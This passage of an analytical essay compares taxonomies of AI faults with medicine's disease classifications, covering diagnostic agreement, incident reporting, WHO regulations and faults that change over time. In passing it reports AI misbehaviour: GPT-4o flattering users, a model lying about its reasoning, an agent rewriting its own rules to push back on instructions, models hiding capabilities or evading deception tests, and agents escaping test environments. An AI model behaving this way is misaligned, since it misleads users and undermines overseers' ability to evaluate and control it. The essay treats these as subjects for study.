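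Engineers can also sometimes fix a fault before anyone agrees what it is. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Commentators called the problem sycophancy, reward hacking or an alignment failure, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A diagnosis matters more when earlier versions have the same fault, because going back to one of them wouldn't fix it.

### Whether the diagnoses help

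*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) describes 32 AI disorders on the model of a psychiatric manual, and is the only one of these proposals to report a test of agreement. Twelve volunteers read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they picked the most popular answer 83.8 percent of the time, and one pair of experts had a kappa of 0.70. That kappa looks high compared with those from the field trials for the fifth edition of the psychiatric manual, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

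But the volunteers had a much easier task than the psychiatrists. They chose from three disorders, not 32, and some descriptions gave the answer away. In one, researchers had concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three options was a disorder explained as "Lies about its own reasoning process".

As critics of DSM-III pointed out, people can also agree on a diagnosis that isn't much use. All twelve volunteers could have classified Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" as a disorder of seeing false patterns, one of the options, without knowing how to fix the translator.

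Language models that classify things can also agree and be wrong. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compares psychiatry's difficulties with those of four language models that judged which rules an automatic checker could verify. When all four agreed, their verdicts had a precision of 83 percent on rules for AI agents, against 97 to 99 percent on other kinds of rules, because the models tended to wrongly judge the same rules verifiable.

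There is even less evidence that a diagnosis leads to a cure. Jeong describes an AI agent that received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days and never asked what its user meant. It misunderstood 46 percent of them, and 21 percent of those misunderstandings, about seven, led to work that had to be redone. Jeong's diagnosis was "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", and the treatment was an instruction to ask. No work had to be redone in the next ten days, but at the old rate there would have been only two or three cases in that time, and there would have been none about 9 percent of the time by chance. The figures also come from the agent's own reports.

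This agent supplied eight of Jeong's 20 cases, and no other research group has replicated any of the experiments. DSA-1 is at an even earlier stage. Its makers drafted it with language models and without expert consensus, and they propose measuring agreement later.

A better test would be to give two groups of engineers the same faulty systems, but give only one group the diagnoses. If that group repaired no more of the faults than the other, and no faster, the manual would name faults but do little to help engineers fix them.

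### Counting deaths and forecasting disasters

Moriyama and colleagues explain that statistics on causes of death are largely a by-product of laws to prevent the illegal disposal of bodies. In fifteenth-century Italian cities, families could not get a burial certificate until a doctor or surgeon had certified the cause of death. By contrast, in most places a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice can carry on without telling anyone. A reporting scheme for AI incidents would probably miss fewer of them if people had to file a report to get something they wanted, such as an insurance payment.

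Death registration is also far from complete. Of about 61 million deaths in 2023, WHO received a cause for about a third and meaningful ICD codes for about a fifth. The North Africa Post reports that 32 percent of countries have never supplied data on causes of death. Health officials still find the ICD useful, so an AI incident database could be useful with many incidents missing, if its editors had some idea which kinds were missing.

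The worst AI risks, such as an AI takeover, are a harder problem because they have no past cases, and estimates of them rest on experts' forecasts. Doctors can often classify a disease before they know its cause, as they did with plague and AIDS, because they have patients to examine.

An absence of cases is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 2 percent or 0.2 percent, and an official thinks the two equally likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82 percent at the higher risk and 98 percent at the lower one. After ten such years, the probability she assigns to the higher risk should fall only from 50 percent to 45 percent.

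Medicine prepares for diseases that nobody has seen. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X", an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic, to its list of research priorities. This list is separate from the ICD's statistics, where the count for a disease without patients would always be zero. The maintainers of an AI taxonomy could likewise keep forecasts apart from incident counts, so that nobody takes a count of zero to mean that a risk is low.

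### Who can make countries use the same categories

WHO's members adopted regulations in 1967 that oblige countries to use the current ICD when they compile statistics on deaths and illness. The regulations also require each country to publish statistics on causes of death every year and to use a death certificate that clearly shows the underlying cause (WHO, 1967). Countries had six months to object, and later objections had no effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *WHO Nomenclature Regulations, 1967* lists more than 100 parties.

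No organisation has this authority over AI risks. The EU can require companies to assess the risks on its list, but it can't make the United States or China count incidents under the same headings. An AI taxonomy therefore has to attract users, which will be easier if small organisations can use a short version and if its categories match up with those of other schemes.

The lack of a central authority may matter less than it seems. Bertillon's list spread for half a century before WHO existed, because countries wanted figures they could compare. The 1967 regulations contain no penalties, and a country's duty under them can end. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the United States had left WHO on 22 January. Yet that August PAHO, the Pan American Health Organization, reported that American professionals had taken part in training on coding deaths under ICD-11.

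The duty to use a suitable certificate may be the most useful part of the regulations to copy. Governments that can't agree on a taxonomy could start by agreeing on a form for reporting incidents. If two countries record the same facts about each incident, a researcher can sort both sets of reports under either country's categories. She can't check whether countries apply shared categories in the same way if one of them doesn't record what the AI system did.

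### Faults that change within months

American hospitals began using a version of ICD-10 for diagnoses only in October 2015. NCVHS (2024), a committee that advises the US government on health statistics, complained that this version was still based on ICD-10 as published in 1993. But most of the old codes still worked, because conditions such as a broken hip had changed little since then.

AI manuals go out of date much faster than disease manuals. DSA-1's entry on logical errors calls rigorous mathematical proof "unattainable for current models". But in July 2025, three months before the paper on DSA-1 came out, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote full proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

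Even a single agent can change within weeks. Jeong describes an agent whose personality and rules were set out in an identity file that changed 14 times in 30 days. The agent made 12 of those changes itself. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions, while the weights of the underlying model stayed the same. An incident report should therefore preserve the agent's instructions and memory as they were at the time, because naming only the model would leave out a possible cause.

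Categories named after a technique will probably become outdated first. Jeong puts the agent that never asked questions under "RLHF Performance Artifacts", named for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. If developers abandon RLHF and their new agents still don't ask questions, the heading will no longer fit, just as "gouty" and "herpetic" stopped fitting diseases. A category called "fails to ask about ambiguous instructions" would last longer, and coders could record the suspected cause separately.

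Some diseases also change quickly. Influenza viruses change every year, but the ICD keeps influenza as a category while laboratories track the strains. The ICD also has emergency codes for entirely new diseases. AI databases could treat model versions like strains, as long as the new version has recognisably the same kind of fault.

### Faults that respond to being classified

Classifying an AI risk can change how developers and models behave, whereas classifying tuberculosis has no effect on the bacteria. Developers have reasons to prefer a category that gives them lighter duties, and a model may learn to avoid the signs that evaluators look for. For example, *Psychopathia Machinalis* includes a disorder in which an AI system hides what it can do. If a manual lists the signs of that disorder, a later model may be trained on the manual and learn to avoid them.

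Medicine has this problem too, especially in psychiatry. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for the way people change in response to how others classify them. For example, a patient who reads the criteria for a diagnosis may begin to describe her experiences in those terms.

A microbe can escape detection without intending to. In 2006 doctors in the Swedish county of Halland noticed an unexpected fall in chlamydia cases. A variant of the bacterium had lost the piece of DNA that two common tests detected, so people infected with it tested negative and went untreated. As a result, the variant spread most in counties that used those tests.

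The same thing could happen to an AI developer that retrains a model until a deception test no longer finds anything. The training might have removed the deception, or it might have left only the forms that the test misses. To find out which, the developer needs a different test that played no part in the training, so evaluators should keep some tests unpublished.

### Incidents and events that have never happened

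Most of medicine's methods still work for AI incidents if someone keeps good records. For events that have never happened, some methods need changing and others fail.

| Method | AI incidents | Events that have never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Measure agreement between coders | Give them the same incident reports | Give them the same imagined scenarios, which may be tidier than real events |
| Choose an underlying cause | Follow the chain of events that investigators found | The author of the scenario has already chosen the chain |
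| Compare two versions of a taxonomy | Recode the same incidents | Ask comparable groups of experts for forecasts under each version |
| Share out vague cases | Investigate a sample and use the results | There are no cases to investigate |
| Follow a trend | Count incidents, allowing for changes in use and reporting | Repeat the forecasts and count warning signs |

Warning signs are the closest substitute for cases. A regulator worried about losing control of AI could count how often agents escape from test environments, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face. But nobody knows how many escapes to expect for each catastrophe, so a fall from 20 escapes to 10 would not mean that the chance of catastrophe had halved. The agents that still escaped might be more capable or better at hiding.

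Editors also need a way to mark which incidents are warnings. Medicine for AI's *Full Classification Overview* grades severity from 1 to 4 according to the harm to humans. It gives a 1 to a program that circled endlessly in a boat-racing game to collect points. An agent that escaped from a laboratory's test environment and hurt nobody would also receive a 1 if the coder considered only actual harm. A second grade could record the harm that could plausibly have followed. The racing program would receive a 1 on that grade too, while the escape might receive a 4.
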